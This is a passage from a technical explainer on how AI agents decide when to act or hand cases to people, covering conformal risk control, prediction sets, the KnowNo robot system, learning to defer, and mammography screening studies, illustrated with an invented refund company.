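An overall certificate is also only a marginal guarantee, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it may not hold for novel requests alone. A separate 5% certificate for novel requests would require at least 45 labelled examples that the agent answered correctly. Ten novel requests arrive each week, so collecting 45 would take more than a month even if staff could recognise them all, and the following month's requests might be of a different kind.

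### Errors among answers and errors among all cases

Some methods certify the share of all requests that the agent answers wrongly, instead of the selective risk, which is the share of its answers that are wrong. The certified share equals the selective risk multiplied by the answer rate, so it can be low merely because the agent rarely answers. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 requests, answers 2,000 and gets 100 of those wrong. Its selective risk is 5%, but it answers only 1% of all requests wrongly. If it made the same 100 errors on only 500 answers, that share would still be 1%, but its selective risk would be 20%.

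*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends different limits for different goals. If total harm must stay under a fixed limit, it recommends limiting the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. A refund company that can absorb 100 wrong decisions a week could use this approach. If the system should act only on low-risk cases, the paper recommends limiting the average risk per answer, which is the risk that matters to a customer who receives a decision.

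Conformal risk control limits the share of all cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the agent answers a case wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With k wrong answers among n calibration cases, answered or not, the rule is to choose the most permissive threshold for which

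(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the agent may get nine wrong.

The extra 1 stands for the new case, which the rule counts as an error in advance. To see why this is enough, we can imagine someone who knows the right answer to the new case and chooses the most permissive threshold at which the agent answers at most a share α of all n + 1 cases wrongly. That choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so the agent answers it wrongly with probability at most α. The company's threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can only remove errors.

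The proof assumes only exchangeability, but the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too permissive. The 1% guarantee alone implies only that the true share reaches 10% for at most one calibration set in ten. If the cases are independent and the company wants 90% confidence in the 1% limit, the exact binomial bound allows five errors among the 999 cases instead of nine.

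The proof also fails for selective risk, because selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise in this way, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to Google's language model Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then gave ten more answers with some randomness. In response to another prompt, it counted how many of the ten matched the first, and the system abstained when too few did. Using this count required far fewer abstentions than using the answer's log-probability on questions with long answers, and worked about equally well on short trivia questions.

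These certificates are only as reliable as the labels used to count errors. For the long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model judge whether each response matched the reference answer. After checking 100 of these judgements by hand, they could guarantee only that the expected error rate was at most five percentage points above the measured one. A measured rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of 10%.

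### Certifying the answer rate as well

An agent that always abstains never answers wrongly, so it meets any limit on the share of requests answered wrongly. A limit on selective risk is almost as easy to meet. If the refund agent answered only the 45 safest of 10,000 calibration requests and got them all right, it could be certified to have a selective risk of at most 5%, with 90% confidence. At that answer rate, the company would still spend $49,775 a week on staff review, compared with $50,000 with no agent. A useful certificate therefore also needs a minimum answer rate.

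The method in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025, revised 2026) guarantees both under exchangeability. Choosing which cases to answer can break exchangeability, because a threshold computed from the calibration scores alone treats the new case differently from the others. The method therefore includes the new case's score when it sets the threshold, which keeps the answered cases exchangeable with one another, and then applies conformal risk control to them. It must repeat this calculation for every new case. A faster version reuses its thresholds but assumes independent draws.

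The guarantee covers prediction sets, which the method can enlarge until the risk is low enough. On CIFAR-10, with a 70% answer rate and a 10% risk limit, the faster version produced sets of about 2.4 labels on average. An agent that can only pay or refuse can't use a set containing both options to choose between them.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds the selective risk for single answers under exchangeability, with an added penalty that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. The penalty is small when the score ranks cases well, and larger when the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds. The result doesn't include a minimum answer rate.

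In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) jointly certify the selective risk, a minimum answer rate and a lower bound on the value of deploying the system. They assume independent draws and keep the certification data separate from the data used to train the model and choose candidate thresholds. If no candidate threshold qualifies, the procedure returns "infeasible", meaning the company's data don't support the target.

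Yu and Liu's procedure needs much more data when the minimum answer rate is low. With 20 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, their sample-size condition requires at least 561 cases for a minimum of 50%, and 28,045 for a minimum of 1%. In one set of 480 simulated runs, the procedure returned a threshold in 150, and none of those broke its limits. Yu and Liu make no claim about distribution shift.

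Even a certificate that includes a novelty detector covers only familiar cases. In one Learn-then-Test experiment on CIFAR-10, Angelopoulos and colleagues certified that the detector would wrongly reject at most 5% of familiar images, and that prediction sets for the familiar images it accepted would contain the right label at least 99% of the time. The detector also caught more than 99% of images from ImageNet, but this rate was measured on one source of unfamiliar images and was not certified.

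## Using conformal prediction sets to decide between acting and asking

The certificates in the previous section apply to an agent that gives one answer or none. With conformal prediction, the agent produces a prediction set, a list of options built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It acts if the set holds a single option. If the set holds several, it asks a person to choose from them.

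### Building the set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when option y fits case x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives to y.
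2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose an error level α. Let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case x, include every option y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

With 99 calibration requests and an error level of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score happens to be 0.70, the set includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. For the invented requests K, L and M from the section on scores, this gives:

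| Request | Pay | Refuse | Replace | Prediction set | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | pay, refuse | asks |
| L | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | pay | acts |
| M | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | pay, refuse | asks |

If the probabilities are accurate, paying is wrong 42% of the time on L and 40% of the time on K. But the agent acts on L and asks about K, because only K has a second option above 30%. So the size of the set, unlike the best abstention rule, doesn't rank cases by their probability of error.

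A set can also be empty. If q were 0.30, an option would need a probability of at least 70% to enter the set, and none of the three requests has an option that likely. When there are only two options and the agent gets at least 90 of the 99 calibration requests right, q is below 0.5. No set can then hold both options, so the agent asks only when the set is empty.

### Why the set usually contains the right answer

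The proof compares the new case's score with the calibration scores. Suppose that no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the right answer exactly when the right answer's score is at most q. This follows from how the set is built.
2. With q as the 90th smallest of 99 scores, the new score is at most q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores, including itself.
3. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100.

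In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability. Only the third step uses exchangeability, and that step also requires the engineers to fix the model and the score before they use the calibration data. If they trained the model on the calibration cases, it would fit those cases better than the new case, and the new case's score would rank too high.

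The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid sets, but each set is then a random selection of options, large enough to reach the promised coverage. The method does need at least 9 calibration cases for an error level of 10%, and at least 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every option.

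### How coverage varies from one calibration set to another

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, as with conformal risk control, but the company has only one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analysed what a single set guarantees, assuming independent draws from one distribution.

To see how much the coverage varies, we can replace each calibration score with the share of all possible cases that score lower. If the scores are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true coverage is the 90th smallest of the 99 shares. The coverage therefore has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in ten gives coverage below 86%.

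With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is just under 1 percentage point, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. A company that wants 90% coverage from its own calibration set, not just on average, must aim higher than 90%. Vovk's formula for how much higher uses the same binomial calculation as the exact bound in the previous section.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks when more than one option remains

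The best-known use of the single-option rule is KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

A language model first writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters are the scores. Using letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. The researchers calibrated the system on 400 scenarios with known right answers. Labelling these took about an hour and a half for single actions and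 four hours for longer plans.

If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right option isn't there. If the person picks E, they also supply the missing action. As long as the person is always right, the robot fails only when the set misses the right option, so the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee of task success. Ren and colleagues also wanted 99% confidence that the guarantee held for their particular calibration set. With 400 scenarios, guaranteeing 75% success at that confidence requires calibrating for about 80% coverage.

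Option E would also give the refund agent a right answer in the hijacked account case. It prevents a mistake only if the model gives it enough probability, or gives a second option enough to trigger a question. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was biased towards the letters D and E in these tests. The system still met its 85% target with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the Google model used in the main experiments.

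### Plans with several steps

In a longer task, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately also weakens the guarantee for the whole task. With five steps at 95% coverage each, the misses could all fall in different runs, so the guarantee would be only 75%.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. A sequence's score is the highest score among its correct steps, so if the model gives the right actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The highest score is at most q exactly when every step's score is at most q, so the robot can apply the same q at each step without knowing what comes later.

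The calibration sequences include only situations that follow from correct actions. This is enough for the proof because, until the first miss, the robot either takes the right action itself or gets it from a person, and after a miss the run already counts as a failure.

In a hardware experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the model's instructions. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a fixed level, without conformal calibration. The researchers chose that level so that Simple Set's planning error matched KnowNo's in simulation, and ran 50 trials with each of these two methods.

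| Method | Correct plan | Task success | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came within one percentage point of its target and asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still needed a person at least once in 46 of its 50 trials. Much of the 74% success rate therefore depended on the person's help, and these figures don't show whether people would put up with so many requests.

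KnowNo keeps the average set small if the model's probabilities are accurate, but it interrupts a person whether a set has two options or five. Ren and colleagues suggested maximising the number of single-option sets instead. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does something close to this, balancing the share of single-option sets against average set size while preserving coverage.

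### What KnowNo's guarantee assumes

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.
- The person gives correct and faithful help.
- The text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

The third assumption failed in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed the task in only 76%. The second assumption would matter to the refund company. If the agent asked about 40% of requests and staff got 5% of those wrong, the success rate would be 2 percentage points lower.

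Novel cases violate the first assumption. The agent gave the reseller's message a risk score of 0.04, so with q at 0.70 the set contains only "pay", and the agent pays without asking.

### Calibrating whole runs of an agent

An agent that searches records, calls software tools and then makes a decision is like a robot with a long plan, in that its later states depend on its earlier decisions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such runs. Recalibrating the confidence of each prediction doesn't help, because it ignores the dependence between steps. Several recent methods therefore use the whole run, or trajectory. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, uses the log-probabilities of the words generated at every step, not only those in the final answer.

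Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete runs. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the score of the run is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − Sₜ),

where S₁ to Sₜ are the scores of its t steps. Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a run score of about 0.5, so moderate risks add up to a high one. The system accepts a run if its score is at or below a threshold. To set that threshold, the engineers count the calibration runs that the system would accept even though some step failed. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the proof requires only that complete runs are exchangeable with one another.

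A score based only on the final answer can miss earlier failures. If the refund agent opened the wrong customer's order, it could still write a clear, consistent decision about that order. Opoku and Banahene split the accepted failures into those visible in the final answer and those hidden behind an answer that looks fine, but limiting the visible failures doesn't limit the hidden ones.

The test used a program that retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset and used a simple counting tool, but contained no language model. Halfway through, the tasks became harder. The target was to accept wrong answers on at most 8% of tasks. After the change, the rate was 35.5% with a threshold on the final answer. A fixed threshold on the whole run lowered it to 22.9%, still above the target. The full method, which also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones,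 lowered it to 5.5%.

The full method also intervened on 86.4% of the harder tasks. If the 5.5% is a share of all tasks, as the paper defines it, about 40% of the tasks the system accepted were failures (5.5 of every 13.6), and the failure rate stayed within the limit mainly because the system accepted so few tasks.

Other systems use conformal methods to decide when to stop gathering information. *CommCP* (2026) describes earlier work on robots that explore a space until they are confident enough to answer a question about it. It uses conformal prediction to calibrate the messages that several robots exchange as they explore together. For language models that search in several rounds, *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the allowed error among the rounds, because separate guarantees for each round don't guarantee coverage for the final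 answer. After the last round, the prediction set may include "Can't Answer", which counts as correct if none of the model's sampled answers was right. In the paper's experiments, the method reached its target coverage with fewer rounds of search.

A check at the end of a run is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. A refund agent, for example, would have to calculate the run's score before it sends the money. ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm that can stop a run partway through.

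### Errors among the cases the agent acts on

An agent whose prediction sets have 90% coverage can still be wrong on more than 10% of the requests it acts on. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests and its sets miss the right option on 100 of them, as the error level allows. The agent acts on the 600 requests where the set holds one option and asks about the other 400, where the set holds several. If all 100 misses are among the 600, one action in six is wrong.

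For an agent that can only pay or refuse, the misses have to fall this way. A set with both options always contains the right one, so every miss comes from a set with one option or none. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use this to derive the error rate of single-option sets when there are two possible answers and the coverage is exactly 1 − α:

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-option sets.

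If α is 10%, no sets are empty and 60% of sets hold one option, this gives a rate of 16.7%. Empty sets lower the rate because the agent asks about those cases. If 50 of the 1,000 sets were empty and 600 still held one option, the rate would be 8.3%.

At the refund company's prices, 100 wrong decisions cost $10,000 and 400 questions cost $2,000, for a total of $12,000. Sending all 1,000 requests to staff would cost $5,000. If 60% of the sets still held a single option, the agent would need an error level of 3% to bring the error rate of its actions down to 5%. But a stricter level makes the sets larger, so fewer would hold a single option, and the company would have to recalculate.

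KnowNo's guarantee doesn't have this gap because it covers whole tasks, including the parts a person decided, but it doesn't limit the error rate of the actions the robot takes alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises several publications for keeping only the single-label sets to raise accuracy, since conformal prediction guarantees nothing about those sets. It recommends selective classification instead. A company that already uses prediction sets can at least check for the problem by measuring coverage separately for each set size on labelled test cases, as Angelopoulos and Bates suggest.

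Any rule that selects some cases for special treatment can cause the same problem. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage on the selected cases can be far below the promised level, and they correct it by computing q only from calibration cases that the same rule selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the resulting guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − α that the set contains the right answer, given that the rule selected the case. The company could apply this to all claims under $50, for example, but some would still get two-option sets, and once staff took those over, the error rate among the rest could again exceed α.

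### Why no method can promise coverage for every individual case

Ordinary conformal coverage is marginal, meaning that it is guaranteed only on average over all cases, so it can hold even when the sets are useless. In the invented company, 10% of requests should be refused, so an agent whose set is always "pay" has 90% coverage without ever asking. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25.

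Conditional coverage would rule this out by requiring 90% coverage for each individual input. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the distribution, and a very rare kind of request shows why. If one request in a million is of this kind, a calibration set of 1,000 requests will contain none of them 99.9% of the time. Two possible worlds could then differ only in the right answer to these requests, which is "pay" in the first and "lock the account" in the second.

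A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every request in every possible world must include "lock the account" in its prediction set at least 90% of the time in the second world. But the calibration data are the same in both worlds 99.9% of the time, so the method must also include "lock the account" at least 89.9% of the time in the first world, where that option is wrong. The same argument applies to every option and every kind of request, even if similar requests are common.

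Vovk showed that, for almost every input with zero probability of recurring exactly, the set must include each option with probability at least 1 − α. With three options and 90% coverage, the sets must contain at least 2.7 options on average, so the agent would nearly always ask. If the method predicts a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure, its intervals will usually be infinitely long. Inputs that recur exactly are an exception, because the company can calibrate on identical past cases. That might work for a form with a few tick boxes, but not for free text.

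Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with coverage of 1 − α for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to get this is to demand marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, that means 99.5%, because a group making up 10% of cases with a miss rate above 5% would by itself push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. The researchers proved that when inputs vary continuously, no method can do meaningfully better.

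Novel requests make up 0.1% of the refund company's total. To guarantee 90% coverage for them in this way, without knowing which requests they are, the company would need marginal coverage of 99.99%. That takes at least 9,999 calibration cases, and prediction sets with that coverage would probably contain every option on most requests. The guarantee would also require novel requests to keep arriving at the same rate and from the same distribution, and the company can't count on that.

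Stronger guarantees are possible with further assumptions, usually that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. Coverage for individual inputs can then become accurate as the data grow. The similarity assumption is least safe for novel cases, where a request may resemble familiar ones in every measured feature and still need a different answer.

### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

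A company can get separate guarantees for a fixed list of groups by calibrating within each one. Vovk's version computes a p-value for each option y, using only calibration cases from the same group as the new case:

p = (number of those cases that score at least as high as y + 1) / (number of those cases + 1).

The set includes every option with p above α. If all cases are in one group, this gives the same sets as the threshold q. With several groups, each gets its own 90% guarantee, so high coverage on small claims can't compensate for low coverage on large ones. The company can also choose a stricter error level for groups where mistakes cost more.

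Each group needs its own calibration data. An error level of 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases per group, and with 99 per group the 3-point variation described earlier remains. Groups can also overlap, so a new case may belong to several. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group that contains the case and use the most cautious one. Their method gives reasonably narrow predictions only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data.

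Another option is to group cases by their right answer. The agent doesn't know the right answer to a new request, so it compares the score for "refuse" with the scores of past requests that deserved refusal, and the score for "pay" with the scores of those that deserved payment. An agent whose set is always "pay" would no longer meet the guarantee, because at least 90% of the requests that deserve refusal must have "refuse" in their sets.

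Groups can give some protection against novel cases if the company defines them before any examples arrive. For example, the company could define a group for claims by a dead customer's executor, with no calibration cases. If the agent recognises that the executor's claim belongs to this group, the formula gives p = (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1 for every option, so the set contains every option and the agent asks. The reseller's message about forty orders does not fit any group the company thought to define, so the agent would treat it as an ordinary request and pay.

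## Deciding who takes over a case

Both KnowNo's guarantee and Chow's rule with a flat $5 fee assume that the person who takes over a case is always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption. It combines the classifier and its rejector with an expert who may also be wrong. To defer is to abstain and pass the case to this expert, whose mistakes count as the system's own.

### The optimal rule

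Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add up the classifier's losses on the cases it keeps and the expert's losses on the cases it hands over. The rejector can minimise this total one case at a time. For a case x, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right, e(x) the probability that the expert is right, and c the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Answering costs 1 − a(x) on average, and deferring costs 1 − e(x) + c, so the system should defer when

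e(x) − c > a(x).

At the refund company, c is $5/$100, or 0.05, so the agent should hand over a case only if staff are more than five percentage points more likely than it is to be right. If staff were always right, this would be Chow's rule with its 95% threshold. The invented requests below show how the two rules differ.

| Request | Agent right | Staff right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
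|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer denies receiving a parcel | 60% | 55% | $40 | $50 | act |
| Blurred photo of a damaged item | 60% | 90% | $40 | $15 | ask |
| Unclear warranty date | 92% | 96% | $8 | $9 | act |
| Handwritten receipt | 92% | 99% | $8 | $6 | ask |

Chow's rule would send all four cases to staff. In the parcel dispute, this makes things worse even though the agent is very unsure, because staff read the same courier record and believe the customer a little too often. Staff might do much better if they could phone the courier. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who have information the classifier lacks, but the rejector still has to estimate e(x) from the request alone.

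The expert's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for e(x). Suppose staff get 97% of all requests right but only 80% of the ones the agent finds hard. On a hard request where the agent is 85% likely to be right, acting costs $15. Asking would seem to cost $8 based on the staff's overall accuracy, but it actually costs $25.

The same comparison works for other losses and for several experts with different fees. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which deals with numerical predictions, the system consults an expert when the expected reduction in loss exceeds that expert's fee.

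### Training the classifier and the rejector together

To learn the rule, the company needs past requests labelled with the right answer and the staff's decision. It can't train directly on the number of mistakes. A small change to the model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the count gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Engineers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. A surrogate is consistent if fully minimising it, with no limit on the model, produces the optimal decisions.

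Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more option beside the classifier's answers. The model spreads probability over all of them, and its loss on a training case is

−log p(right answer) − log p(defer),

with the second term included only if the expert got that case right. To see why this works, take all cases with the same input, and let η(k) be the probability that answer k is right. The average loss is then −Σ η(k) log p(k) − e log p(defer). Such a sum is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to their weights, which gives p(k) = η(k)/(1 + e) and p(defer) = e/(1 + e). "Defer" therefore gets the highest probability exactly when e exceeds the largest η(k).

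For the blurred photo, suppose "pay" is right with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4. The weights of "pay", "refuse" and "defer" are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so the model's probabilities are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, and it defers. For the parcel dispute, "pay" and "refuse" have the same chances of being right, but the model's probabilities are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so it chooses "pay". This version ignores the $5 fee for asking. A more general version can include the fee because it weights each option by how much less it costs than the most expensive one.

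A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. That also gives the optimal rule if both models can represent any pattern, but real models can't. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, where the expert handles the larger group perfectly and the classifier can only draw a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and probably separates the right answers in neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, the larger group can be left to the expert and the line can fit the smaller group well.

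If the company needs to know how reliable the expert is, the surrogate can give an impossible estimate. Solving p(defer) = e/(1 + e) for e gives e = p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)), which for the blurred photo is 0.47/0.53, or about 0.9. But nothing in the model keeps p(defer) from rising above one half, and when it does, the estimate of e exceeds 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds of image and 20% on five others. The estimate exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images.

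Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each answer, and another, always between 0 and 1, for whether the expert will be right. This last output differed from the expert's actual accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the earlier method after values above 100% were cut to 100%. Across their experiments, the new method was about as accurate as the old one or better. It is the better choice for a company that expects the price of asking the expert to change, because applying a new price after training requires a usable estimate of e.

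### When the expert's time is limited

A flat fee leaves out the delay each deferred case causes for those behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for a queue, assuming that experts are always right. The system should defer when the model's accuracy on a case is below 1 − M/C, where C is the cost of a mistake and M is the fee plus the expected future cost of making the queue one case longer. If a deferred refund request caused $10 of delay, M would be $15 and the threshold would fall from 95% to 85%. With staff who are right 96% of the time, the same reasoning would lower it to 81%.

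The threshold falls as the queue grows, and when the queue is full the system has to answer every case itself. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and an expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case each round. The threshold would have been 75% without the waiting penalty, but with it the threshold could never exceed 69%, even when no cases were waiting.

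### Evidence from medical screening

CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, was an early test of deferral on medical data. It learned from an AI model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. On a large set of UK mammograms, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, with a further opinion when they disagreed, at the same rate of missed cancers. It would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI models. Google DeepMind called the medical settings hypothetical because CoDoC worked on existing records and didn't affect anyone's care.

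*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German observational study of a related system in routine use. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. The AI system tagged 57% of examinations as normal, prepared an alert for the 1.5% it scored as highly suspicious, and abstained on the remaining 42%. A radiologist saw the alert only after judging the examination unsuspicious, which limits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

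When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3, so the extra cancers didn't come from recalling more women. Some of the extra cancers were at a very early stage and might never have caused harm.

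In PRAIM, radiologists also read the examinations tagged as normal, so the study didn't test full deferral. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers in those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read them. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and the reading workload fell by 57%. This is encouraging evidence for letting the system decide the clearest cases, but it is a calculation, and radiologists might behave differently if they saw only the other 43% of examinations.

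### How people decide when the machine abstains

In PRAIM, some radiologists used the AI-supported software for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, including many of the uncertain cases. Eisemann and colleagues say this was partly because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to discuss suspicious cases jointly. This habit put more cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to reweight the data to compare similar readers and similar examinations.

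Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading examinations the system tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those where it abstained and 99 seconds on those it scored as highly suspicious. The study can't show whether they slowed down because the tag was missing or because the images were harder. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

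None of these figures measures whether people become more or less accurate when told that the machine has abstained. The CoDoC study didn't measure this either, because it used opinions that clinicians had already recorded. A notice of abstention might make clinicians more careful, or more likely to suspect disease in a healthy patient. Verma and Nalisnick cite an experiment in which AI advice misled physicians who had at first been confident of the right diagnosis, so it may also matter whether staff see the agent's tentative choice. The refund company should estimate e(x) from decisions that staff make on deferred requests, with the same notice on the screen, rather than from decisions they made before the agent existed.

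### Experts whose accuracy changes

Even a good estimate of e(x) can go out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method lets e depend on time as well as on the case. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, estimates the expert's current reliability from the usual pattern over a session and from results on earlier deferred cases.

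The researchers tested it on photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Compared with a rule that ignored time, it raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned each expert's usual pattern. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from that pattern.

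Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model how an expert's accuracy changes with the number of cases already handed over. Their simulated experts improve briefly and then tire, so referring an easy case now can make the expert less accurate on a harder one later. In one test the classifier was right 65% of the time, while the experts peaked at 80–100% and could fall to 40–50%. A policy trained to account for workload was more accurate than earlier methods at every answer rate on four image datasets, but the tests used only simulated fatigue.

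*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets both the available experts and their accuracy vary from case to case. The system receives feedback only on whether the action it chose was correct, so it sometimes chooses at random to gather feedback on other actions.

A system that learns during use may never get a label for a case it answers alone. If early results make the system look better than it is, it stops deferring and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. Saketos and colleagues avoid premature confidence by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. On medical exam questions, two language models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 of their sampled answers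 agreed. A rule that relied on such agreement without checking it against reviews had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best rule that learned from reviews.

The four methods make different assumptions about what changes and what the system finds out.

| Method | What may change | What stays fixed | Feedback during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | The expert's accuracy over time | The relation between inputs and right answers | Whether the expert was right, on deferred cases only |
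| Zhang and colleagues | The expert's accuracy with workload | The task and the general shape of the fatigue curve | None needed beyond a count of deferred cases |
| Duy and colleagues | Inputs, available experts and their accuracy | The relation between inputs and right answers | Whether the chosen action was right, and its cost |
| Saketos and colleagues | The length of the queue | The mix of cases, the model's accuracy at each confidence level, and experts who are always right | The right answer, on deferred cases only, after review |

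Some companies get better feedback. If the right answer to every refund request eventually became known, the agent could check its own choice even on requests that staff decided. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes this case, in which the system must still pay to learn what the expert would have said.

### When neither estimate has support

On a novel case, the data don't support an estimate of either a(x) or e(x). A surrogate loss is an average over training cases, so it doesn't directly constrain what the model does with inputs absent from them. If no training request covers forty orders, two rejectors that differ only on such requests have the same training loss, and consistency doesn't help to choose between them, even if one always defers these requests and the other never does.

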